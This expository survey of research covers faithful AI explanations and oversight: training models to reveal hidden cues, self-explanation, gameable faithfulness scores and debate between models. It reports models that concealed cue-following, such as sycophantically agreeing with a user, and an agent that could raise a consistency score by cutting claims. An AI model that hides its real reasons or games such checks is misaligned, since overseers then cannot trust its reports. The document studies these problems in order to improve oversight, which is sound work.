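Suppose a loan file includes a note that a senior colleague favours refusal. The model refuses the application, but approves it when the note is removed. If its reasoning mentions only the applicant's debts, the simulator will predict a refusal in both cases and be wrong about the second. In the rewritten reasoning, the model might say that the debts are acceptable but it is deferring to the colleague.

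Training tries to reduce a loss that has two parts. One part makes the faithful reasoning more likely, and the other, with 40 percent of the weight, makes the misleading reasoning less likely. Each example's weight also depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator compared with seeing the answer alone. The researchers added many of the model's original answers to the second inputs to keep those answers from changing during training.

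The training isn't meant to stop the model from following cues. In one test, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her and gave moral reasons. After training, it still gave in, but it wrote that people would typically judge this unacceptable and that it would adjust its response to match her view, so a reader could tell that it was following her cue.

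### Large gains on cues, small gains elsewhere

Hase and Potts measured success on cues as the geometric mean of the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator detected and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identified as uninfluenced. A simulator that never flags an answer as influenced therefore scores zero, even if most answers are uninfluenced. Training raised this score by about 35 points. On a set of logic questions, the simulator detected 12 percent of influenced answers before training and 87 percent afterwards, with false alarms on fewer than 3 percent of uninfluenced answers.

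Telling the model how the test worked also helped, but training beat the best instructions by at least 25 points. Rewriting worked better than reinforcement learning alone, which took more than ten hours to reach a score that rewriting reached in two. On cues that the model hadn't seen in training, rewriting reached 81 percent and reinforcement learning about 67 percent. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words on average, while rewriting barely changed its length.

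For a broader test, a language model wrote related questions, for example by replacing "most" with "least" or a mixture of minerals with a mixture of gases. The researchers kept the pairs where the simulator disagreed with the model about the right answer, so that the simulator would have to rely on the model's reasoning. The simulator's accuracy on this test rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, the gain came from changes in the model's answers, which became easier to predict without the reasoning. There was no gain on general knowledge questions.

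The 35 and 2 points are on different scales, but the contrast is still large, probably because the cue experiment has one suspected cause, which the rewriter knows. With ordinary questions, nobody can tell the model which sentence to add. Rewriting succeeded for nearly all the cue examples but for at most 70 to 80 percent of the others. Training on either type of example also didn't improve results on the other.

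The gains also carried over poorly to cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. One Qwen model's score rose from 34 to 72 percent for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 percent for cues against one, even though cues against an answer changed the model's answers almost as often. Hase and Potts connect this to language models' known difficulties with negation. Overseers therefore should not assume that a model that reports following advice will also report heeding a warning.

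Accuracy on the questions themselves usually fell by 1 or 2 points. Hase and Potts expect that also rewarding correct answers would prevent this loss.

### Models that learn to describe themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer direct questions about their own workings, using existing interpretability methods to produce the correct answers. In one task, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and ran Qwen3-8B with and without it. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to say whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer, and if so, what the new answer would be. In another task, the copy had to predict the effect of replacing part of the network's internal activity.

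| Model giving the explanation of Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Replacing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The figures are the percentage of completely correct explanations. They suggest that a model has useful information about itself that another model can't easily learn from examples, but needs training to express it.

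A third task was to describe which inputs activate particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B described these features better than Qwen3-8B did, and at least as well as a Llama model almost nine times its size. But its close relative Llama-3-8B did about equally well. Li and colleagues found that models explained the target model better when their internal activity resembled the target's. The advantage may therefore come from similarity rather than from being the same model.

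Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained nearly the same two models on varied edits to real prompts. It may be easier for a model to learn how a single type of hint affects it than to learn the many causes of its behavior in ordinary conversations. Li and colleagues also had tens of thousands of training examples.

Variety in the training data seems to have other benefits. Karvonen and colleagues' models got better at predicting whether removing a cue would change their answer, although the training had not targeted such cues. They also improved on prompts from a different source, which suggests that the training generalises. Their predictions were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that read the same conversations. After training on open-ended explanations, a large Qwen model correctly attributed its answers to cues 68 percent of the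 time, up from 59, but a small one didn't improve.

Li and colleagues warn that people may rely too heavily on models that describe themselves well. They want overseers to check such descriptions in high-stakes cases with experiments or other interpretability methods.

### From one style of explanation to another

A model that learns to give one kind of explanation may get better at others. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tested this with three styles of explanation in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. The model had to name the most important word in a text, return the text with that word blanked out, or change a word so that its answer would flip. Re-running the model on the edited text showed whether its answer changed.

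To produce training examples, the researchers blanked out each word in turn and found the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. For a 13-billion-parameter model that judged the sentiment of tweets, training on these examples raised the explanations' pass rate from 14 to 26 percent for naming a word, from 11 to 20 percent for blanking it out, and from 30 to 60 percent for replacing it. Training on correct sentiment labels didn't help.

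Improvements also carried over between styles. For instance, models trained only to name the important word became better at removing or replacing it. Improvements carried over less well to new tasks. After training on tweets, models got better at naming important words by 7 points on a logic task and 4 points on news topics, but they showed no reliable gains in the other two styles.

The low scores are partly due to the check. The researchers tried every word in a sample of tweets, and even the most influential word changed the model's answer in only 30 percent of them. Since there were only two possible answers, no other single word would have changed the answer in the rest. So for most tweets, a model that correctly names the most important word still fails the check. A developer who trains on such a score should know how well the best possible explanation would do, or she may penalise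 the model for true statements.

### Vague rules that always hold

The opposite problem arises when an explanation is too vague to fail a check. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained a small Llama model to state rules that matched how it handled sensitive requests. Before training, its stated rule was not to respond to requests involving discrimination, but it wrote an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers when asked. In early training attempts, the model often ended up giving "be safe" as its principle for every situation. This may have been true by the standard of safety the model applied, but it didn't show which requests the model would refuse.

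The researchers changed both the question and the reward. The model had to state a rule for what it would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. Several AI judges with different ethical outlooks then scored whether its response followed the rule. The judges were likely to disagree about a vague rule, which lowered its average score. The training requests also had to include some the model would refuse and some it would answer, because a vague rule and a precise one look equally good if the model answers everything. This problem arose with a more permissive Qwen model, which rarely refused anything.

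To test the resulting rules, another model used them to write new requests that the Llama model should refuse or answer. Before training, the Llama model refused 36 percent of the requests that its rule implied it would refuse. After training, it refused 92 percent and still answered 99 percent of the requests it was supposed to answer.

Pres and colleagues could also make the model's stated rules and behaviour match by changing the behaviour instead of the rules. This reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 15 to 0.5 percent, but refusals of ordinary requests rose from 1 to 10 percent. The stated rules remained vague, and another model made worse predictions with them than with no rule. A developer therefore has to decide in advance whether to change the rules or the behaviour. An auditor who wants to learn how a lender's model already treats applicants needs the behaviour to stay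 fixed, while a lender may want the model to start following its written policy.

A model can also improve on one test of faithfulness without improving on others. In several tests, researchers alter a model's written reasoning, for example by inserting a mistake or cutting it short, and check whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that training for the inserted-mistake test didn't consistently improve results on the shortened-reasoning test. In one case, training for the shortened-reasoning test didn't clearly improve results even on that test. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that all such tests are proxies, because nobody can measure faithfulness directly, and recommends using several. A developer could train on one and keep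 the others for evaluation.

### A score that rewards saying less

If a score averages over the claims in an explanation, a model can raise it by leaving out the claims that might fail. In *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026), Lee, Kim and Park stress-tested such a score, which they had designed themselves. Their AI agent builds small prediction models and gives reasons for its design, for example that an applicant's income is an important input. To test this reason, a program removes the income, retrains the prediction model and measures how much its accuracy falls. It negates the agent's other reasons in a similar way. The rationale consistency score is, in its basic form, the average fall in accuracy:

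score = (1/*n*) × the sum of the falls in accuracy over all *n* claims,

where a claim counts as zero if accuracy doesn't fall. Suppose an agent gives eight reasons, and only one matters, with a fall of 4 percentage points. The score is 0.5 points. If the agent deletes the other seven reasons, the score rises to 4 points, although the prediction model is exactly the same. Lee and colleagues call this claim minimization.

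They looked for it in six tasks, including credit scoring. In their original system, the score had so little weight that the agent had almost no reason to manipulate it. When they increased its weight more than a hundredfold, the number of claims still didn't fall significantly, even with a different search method and more attempts.

This is weak evidence that the score is safe. The agent made at most 38 attempts per run, and its feedback didn't include the number of claims. When the researchers explained the scoring rule and told the agent to state fewer claims, it cut them by 18 to 35 percent on four of the six tasks. So the agent could shorten its lists, but didn't discover the benefit on its own. Longer training with more informative feedback might change the result. The program also tested some claims together, so deleting one didn't always raise the score as the formula suggests.

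A different problem appeared when the agent could test up to four inputs before giving its reasons. On the credit task, the share of tested claims that passed rose from 40 to 50 percent, and the agent made slightly fewer claims. But the consistency score on data the agent hadn't seen fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Someone who looked only at the share of passed claims would have thought the explanations had improved. The program caps the score for prediction models with few inputs, which may explain part of the drop. On four of the six tasks, the agent made fewer claims and more of them passed, but most of these changes were no larger than the variation between identical runs.

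The study used only one language model, six tasks and three runs per setting, so it can't show how common either problem is. Lee and colleagues' practical advice doesn't depend on how common the problems are. They recommend reporting the number of claims separately from the score and measuring faithfulness on data not used in the check.

### Counting what was claimed

A good score should reflect both how much an explanation claimed and how much of it passed the check. Counting the claims that pass isn't enough, because a model can raise the count by repeating one claim in different words. Subtracting points for false claims discourages guessing, but it doesn't discourage this kind of repetition.

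A better measure is what the claims let an overseer predict. Suppose the loan model's overseer chooses 20 changed applications and can predict 14 of the decisions without an explanation. The table compares three invented explanations by normalized gain, the share of her errors that an explanation eliminates.

| Explanation | Claims that survive | Share that survive | Correct predictions | Normalized gain |
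|---|---|---|---|---|
| One true reason, the applicant's debts | 1 of 1 | 100% | 15 of 20 | 17% |
| Eight different reasons, two of them false | 6 of 8 | 75% | 18 of 20 | 67% |
| The debts, reworded eight times | 8 of 8 | 100% | 15 of 20 | 17% |

The second explanation helps her most, and the normalized gain ranks it first, whereas an average would rank it last. The normalized gain also gives an empty explanation a score of zero. It only works this way if the test includes applications about which the explanation implies nothing. Simulation precision leaves those applications out, so a model could raise its score by explaining less.

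This score takes more work, because the overseer needs 20 runs and two predictions for each. She should also hide her choice of changes from the model, which could otherwise explain only the factors she will test.

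## Experiments with people who check AI explanations

In the training experiments, programs and other models did nearly all the checking. A human overseer may be less thorough, because checking the model's answer takes much more effort than accepting it. Experiments with people can show which explanations they check and whether their decisions improve.

### Why an explanation has to help with checking

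If an AI system is right 90 percent of the time and a person 70 percent, anything that makes the person agree with the system more often, even a meaningless explanation, will raise her score. But the system would still do better without her. Researchers therefore look for complementary performance, in which the person and the system together do better than either alone. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can achieve this only to the extent that it lets the person verify the system's answer.

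Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The system's answer is that a route leads from the entrance to the exit, and it highlights one. A person can check the answer by following the line and looking for walls. Without the line, she would have to solve the maze herself or decide blindly whether to trust the answer. They compare the line to the evidence that makes a "yes" to an NP-complete problem quick to check. One such problem is whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no connected points match. Finding a colouring can take exponentially long, but checking one only requires looking at each connection.

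Even a poor system can help if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80 percent of images correctly and a system that gets only 10 percent right. If the person can always tell when the system is right, she accepts those answers and classifies the other 90 percent of images herself, for a total accuracy of 82 percent.

Some checks can confirm an AI's answer but can't show that it is wrong. If the highlighted route crosses a wall, the person knows that this route is wrong, but another might exist, so she still has to solve the maze. A valid route also doesn't show that its exit is the nearest of three. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest route to each exit would help, though the person would still have to trust that no shorter routes exist.

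Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they allow verification. A highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia can confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review can't confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

The argument covers single decisions, where an explanation doesn't need to be faithful. A highlighted route is just as useful even if the system guessed the exit and worked out the route afterwards. Fok and Weld leave out debugging and auditing, which require claims about the model.

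### Twenty-nine comparisons

Fok and Weld tested their argument against 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanations did not produce complementary performance, in which people and AI together do better than either alone. In three more, they did, but people and AI also did better together when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The five clear successes involved trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two multiple-choice tasks with interactive explanations. According to Fok and Weld, only the explanations in these five comparisons let people verify the AI's answers.

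Eighteen of the comparisons used feature importance, which shows the parts of the input that most influenced the output. Seventeen of these failed, and the other was one of the three unclear cases. We would expect this from the argument, because an applicant's debts can be the main influence on a refusal even when the refusal is wrong.

The match is less impressive because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. Many of the failures also came from tasks such as predicting whether someone will reoffend, where the available facts don't determine the answer and no explanation could let someone check it. A fairer test keeps the task the same and varies only how hard the explanation is to check.

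### Making the check easier or harder

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test with mazes. In five studies, 731 people had to pick the correct exit from four, with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right 80 percent of the time, and people working alone in pilot studies did about as well. The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

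The researchers expected people to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. Highlighted routes reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The researchers had also expected an effect in the 25 by 25 mazes.

Written directions such as "left, up, right" describe the same route as a highlighted line but are harder to follow. People who received them accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the line, and about as many as people with no explanation. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

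In another study, people could spend part of a 100-credit payment on an explanation. They spent about 17 credits more for a highlighted route in a medium-sized maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

The clearest explanation turned the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But a program that can detect the crossing could reject the answer without a person. The experiments also made checking unusually reliable, because every wrong answer came with a route that visibly went through a wall. A language model's explanation for a wrong answer may have no such visible flaw.

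### How long people take to check a rule

The loan model's decision rule has a single condition, but a rule for a complicated model may have many. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured which kinds of complexity slow people down. They recruited 600 people to check whether a recommended meal or medicine for an alien followed from a set of rules and some facts about the alien. They used aliens so that people would not rely on what they already knew. The table shows by how many seconds each addition lengthened a check.

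| Addition to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| One more item in the recommendations a rule gives | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| One more newly defined concept | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 2.4 | 2.1 |

New concepts slowed people most. For example, one line might define "windy" as "coughing or checking the news", and a second might list what to eat when it is windy. Putting the full definition inside the second line saved 12 to 15 seconds. The researchers had expected separate definitions to be quicker to use.

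Accuracy changed little, partly because the analysis left out people who had failed the practice questions. Careful readers can apparently cope with a longer rule by taking more time.

A follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), compared three uses of such rules. People took 4 to 16 seconds longer to check a given output than to predict the output from the rules, and 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about changed inputs. Checking an answer is therefore not always quicker than working it out, though it saves time when the answer is hard to find, as in the largest mazes.

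In both studies, people checked only whether an answer followed from the rules, not whether the rules described a model correctly.

### Rules and weights

A model's owner could instead explain it with weights, numbers that show how much each field counts for or against an outcome. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared the two formats in a study of 340 people. One model rated wines as good or poor, and another classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, each from six attributes. Some people saw a small decision tree, some saw a weight for each attribute, and others saw a mixture of the two. The trees and the weights each agreed with the model in 90 percent of the cases that the researchers chose for the test.

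Participants first predicted the model's outputs, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. They then tried to flip an output by changing one attribute. The table gives their success rates for the comparisons where the two formats clearly differed.

| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the mushroom model, explanation in view | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predicting the wine model from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
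| Flipping the wine model's output | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Rules were hard to remember. When they were hidden, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points for mushrooms and 11 for wine, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. An overseer who can keep the explanation in view therefore has less reason to avoid rules. The better format also depended on the model. Weights suited the wine attributes, which had fairly steady effects, while a decision tree fitted the mushroom data better.

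People found it much harder to flip the model's output than to predict it, partly because the explanations' thresholds often differed from the model's. Ordinary users might do worse than these participants, since the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed questions about how the explanations worked.

### Explanations and sources for language models' answers

Language models usually explain their answers in prose, which is quick to read but may be hard to verify. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues asked 162 people to judge facts that a model had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30 percent of the facts were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a model's explanation of why the answer was right.

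| Support | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column is an estimate based on the accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, because people with explanations accepted almost all the right answers as well as most of the wrong ones. An overseer who looked only at average accuracy would have missed a large drop in the number of errors people caught.

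This result fits Fok and Weld's argument and also shows that an explanation can be easy to read without being easy to check. People could compare the answer with the article by using the paragraphs, whereas the explanation gave them another model's claims. The researchers had instructed the explaining model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although its output sometimes included objections. An explanation that gives the case for and against an answer might cause less over-reliance, which is one reason researchers are interested in debate.

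Short extracts have limits too. For simple facts such as a study's location, the kind of support made no difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people given the full article did better than people given explanations. They scored somewhat higher than people given three paragraphs too, though this difference could be due to chance. A paragraph can confirm that an item belongs in a list without showing whether the list is complete.

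Irons and colleagues excluded people who had not opened the supporting information. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) included the many people who ignored it. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both an explanation and links. The table shows how often people's final answers were right.

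| Shown with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Links improved accuracy in both cases, but adding an explanation to the links cancelled most of their benefit when the AI was wrong.

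Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Those who did spent about two minutes on the question instead of one. When the AI's answer was wrong, they still answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who were offered links and didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to open the links, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Most people who opened a link still ended up with the wrong answer, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of sources cited by AI products.

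An explanation that allows verification is therefore not enough, because people may skip the check or do it badly. One reason, according to the cost-benefit account, is that participants were paid the same however many questions they got right, so extra checking earned them nothing. A professional overseer has more at stake, but she may also have hundreds of answers to check.

Some explanations contradicted themselves, so people could refute them without looking anything up. In one, the AI said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then put the populations at about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still accepted wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 percent when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong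 answers contained a contradiction, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

### Reasoning that is easier to follow

A developer can also make the same reasoning easier to check by changing its layout. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues showed 125 people solutions to grade-school maths problems, as plain text or in one of three interactive formats. The participants had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, find the wrong step.

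| Format | Errors detected | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 |
| Coloured text, one step at a time | 80.6% | about 60 |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | about 60 |
| Diagram of the calculation | 85.6% | 57.9 |

The diagram made people faster and more accurate. Since the reasoning was the same in every format, this strongly supports designing explanations to be easy to check. However, 90 percent of the solutions in the researchers' collection contained an error. People who expect mostly correct answers may check less carefully, and the results provide little evidence about how often the new formats would lead people to reject a correct solution.

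Highlighting had a less favourable effect in *HoT* (2025), where a model marked the facts in the question that each step of its reasoning used. People judged answers in nearly 25 percent less time, but the highlights also made them more inclined to believe the answers. The two studies differ in several ways, so they don't show that diagrams are safer than highlights. A developer who tests a new layout should measure how often people accept wrong answers as well as how long they take.

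*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that participants who agreed with a model's verdict detected fewer flaws in its reasoning. Detection rates stayed about the same when the researchers excluded fast responses, so haste doesn't seem to explain how often people missed flaws. An overseer could judge the reasoning before seeing the verdict, although many explanations reveal the verdict early.

### Teams that do better than either member

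In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind achieved complementary performance on a realistic task, at first without any explanations. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini models. For each sentence, an AI rater searched the web and judged whether the sentence was accurate, repeating this 50 times. Its confidence was the share of runs that agreed.

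The AI rater was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences, and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or less, people were right on 71.3 percent and the AI on 60.5 percent. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. The researchers chose the 62 percent limit because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones. A range of other limits also beat the AI alone.

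This result shows that an overseer can sometimes gain more from knowing which answers to check than from explanations. Here repeated runs of the model provided that information, so nobody had to read an explanation. The result doesn't contradict Fok and Weld's argument, which is about explanations.

The researchers then gave people help with the uncertain sentences. Showing them only search results and quotations raised the team's total to 91.3 percent. This evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led people to rely on the AI too much. As in the study by Irons and colleagues, people did better with material they could check than with another model's conclusion.

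*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also focused on questions where an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. Another group answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. This avoided the uneven effect, but people also lost the benefit of good advice. When the AI was right, they scored 25.1 points lower than people who saw the two answers, and therefore about 8 points lower than people with no help.

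The best kind of help can change as people gain experience. Jain and colleagues' raters improved with practice until even the search results and quotations no longer helped, and help that included the AI's own judgments made them less accurate. A short experiment with beginners may therefore be a poor guide to how experienced overseers will work. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, design guidance based on Fok and Weld's idea, warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with the system's actual users.

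## Experiments with judges who hear a debate

An opponent can help a judge check an answer by pointing out where it may be wrong. In theory, this can reduce the judge's work to a single disputed step. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, people who use AI models are often in a similar position to the judge in consultancy, because they have to decide whether to accept one model's answer. But in many of these experiments, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

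### Debates about a hidden text

In 2022, experiments with one or two rounds of debate failed to make judges significantly more accurate. Debate worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), where human judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate between people and 74 percent after hearing one adviser. Debates between GPT-4 models did not help.

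*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports that debate between language models can help a judge choose the right answer. Two models that could read a science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. A judge who couldn't see the story chose between the answers after three rounds. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations.

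| Help for the judge | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Much of this improvement may come from the quotations. In a further test with a model judge, accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote. It rose well above its level in the normal format when they could only quote, because their own arguments had helped the debater defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, since a debater could otherwise invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

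The consultants could also use verified quotations, so the marking alone can't explain why debate did better than consultancy. Debate may have done better because a debater can refute the other side, or because every debate includes a model looking for quotations that support the right answer, while only half of the consultancies do. In consultancy, the judges' most common error was failing to get the key quotations from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. Giving the judge two independent advisers, one for each answer, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

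The experiment also somewhat supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and choosing the most convincing. This helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer, so the judge's accuracy rose. When the researchers did the same for consultants, accuracy fell.

Human judges did no better when they questioned the debaters than when they read a finished debate. An overseer could save effort by skipping the questions and relying on the judges' confidence instead. When Khan and colleagues kept only the judgments in which people were at least 75 percent confident, 65 percent of the judgments remained, and 94 percent of those were correct.

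### Debates about a visible answer

An overseer often has all the documents but lacks the time or skill to use them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) includes such tasks, among them maths and coding problems. Debate helped mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Otherwise it was little better than letting the judge answer alone.

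*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated when debate helps even if nothing is hidden from the judge. A proposer model wrote a program for a coding problem, or solved a puzzle by working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A critic then decided whether to agree with the answer, and both could argue for their views. A weaker judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and had to decide whether the answer was correct.

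The researchers used a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge who accepts everything does badly. The table compares judging with one critique to judging from the answer alone, and judging after a full debate to judging after hearing only the proposer defend the answer. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own, such as tracing the program on an example.

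| Debaters | Judge | Task | Points gained from one critique | Points gained from full debate | Judge checked, proposer only | Judge checked, full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 18.5 | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 17.7 | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 14.0 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | −1.6 | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
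| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 2.3 | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings, but the small differences in the last two could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge tests the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

In one successful case, a program had to build a tree, a branching network, from *n* points so that the sizes of all its branches added up to a given total. The program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the program on the problem's examples and one trivial case, then accepted it. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge made up a new test case and found the error.

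In one failed case, the critic correctly warned that a program gave the wrong output for the input 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for 0 and accepted it with 99 percent confidence. The judges in this experiment had to trace programs by reading them, but an overseer with a computer could check such a claim by running the program once. This would also protect her from false objections. The code critics rejected a correct program in 3 to 11 percent of all cases, often after tracing it wrongly.

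The evidence for the two conditions is limited. In both pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge also checked less. The experiment therefore can't show which of these mattered, or whether the weaker models had some other problem. A single AI model measured how often the judges checked, and nobody compared its ratings with a person's.

In the three successful pairings, the judge's score after seeing the critique was within 3 points of the critic's own score, so an overseer could have done about as well by using the critic's verdict without a judge. A judge who checks the critic's claims would matter more if the critic were dishonest, but the researchers did not test dishonest critics.

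### One critique instead of a debate

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In 94 to 99 percent of cases in the successful pairings, judges who saw only that statement reached the same verdict as after a full debate. The table shows the estimated cost per task, excluding the proposer's original answer.

| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-122B, code | Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, puzzles |
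|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | $0.016 | $0.06 | $0.43 |
| Answer and one critique | $0.021 | $0.13 | $0.76 |
| Answer and the proposer's defence | $0.035 | $0.22 | $1.48 |
| Full debate | $0.059 | $0.49 | $1.55 |

One critique took between a quarter and half the resources of a full debate. It also took fewer resources than having the proposer defend its answer, and was much more useful. Hearing a defence made judges more willing to accept answers, including wrong ones. Compared with hearing only the proposer, a full debate reduced wrongly accepted answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how many were wrongly rejected. This reduction is particularly useful for training, where accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for a mistake.

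Improving the judge can replace some of this help. When Elasky and colleagues also used the 122-billion-parameter model as the judge for the first pairing, the gain from full debate was 3.3 points instead of 14.0. Giving the smaller judge simpler instructions reduced the gain to 7.3 points. With both changes, it was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. In each case, the gain shrank because the judge did better without debate. An overseer should therefore try to improve the judge before adding a debate.

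She also needs a reliable way to tell whether debate is working. In an earlier experiment by the same group, on different coding problems, judges accepted 90 percent of incorrect programs after a debate, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the answer. The researchers blamed faulty problem descriptions and tests. An AI-assisted review later found at least one fault in 646 of the 1,140 problems. In one, the description specified a series that included both the first and last day, but the test accepted only a series one day shorter. Both debaters followed the description and the judge agreed with them, so all three were marked wrong.

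### People who start with the wrong belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied whether debate can change a judge's mind. They ran five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with model judges. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research.

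People chose which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. One copy argued for the true statement and the other for the false one. Each copy spoke three times, in at most 100 words. In one experiment, people heard from a single adviser instead. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
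| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

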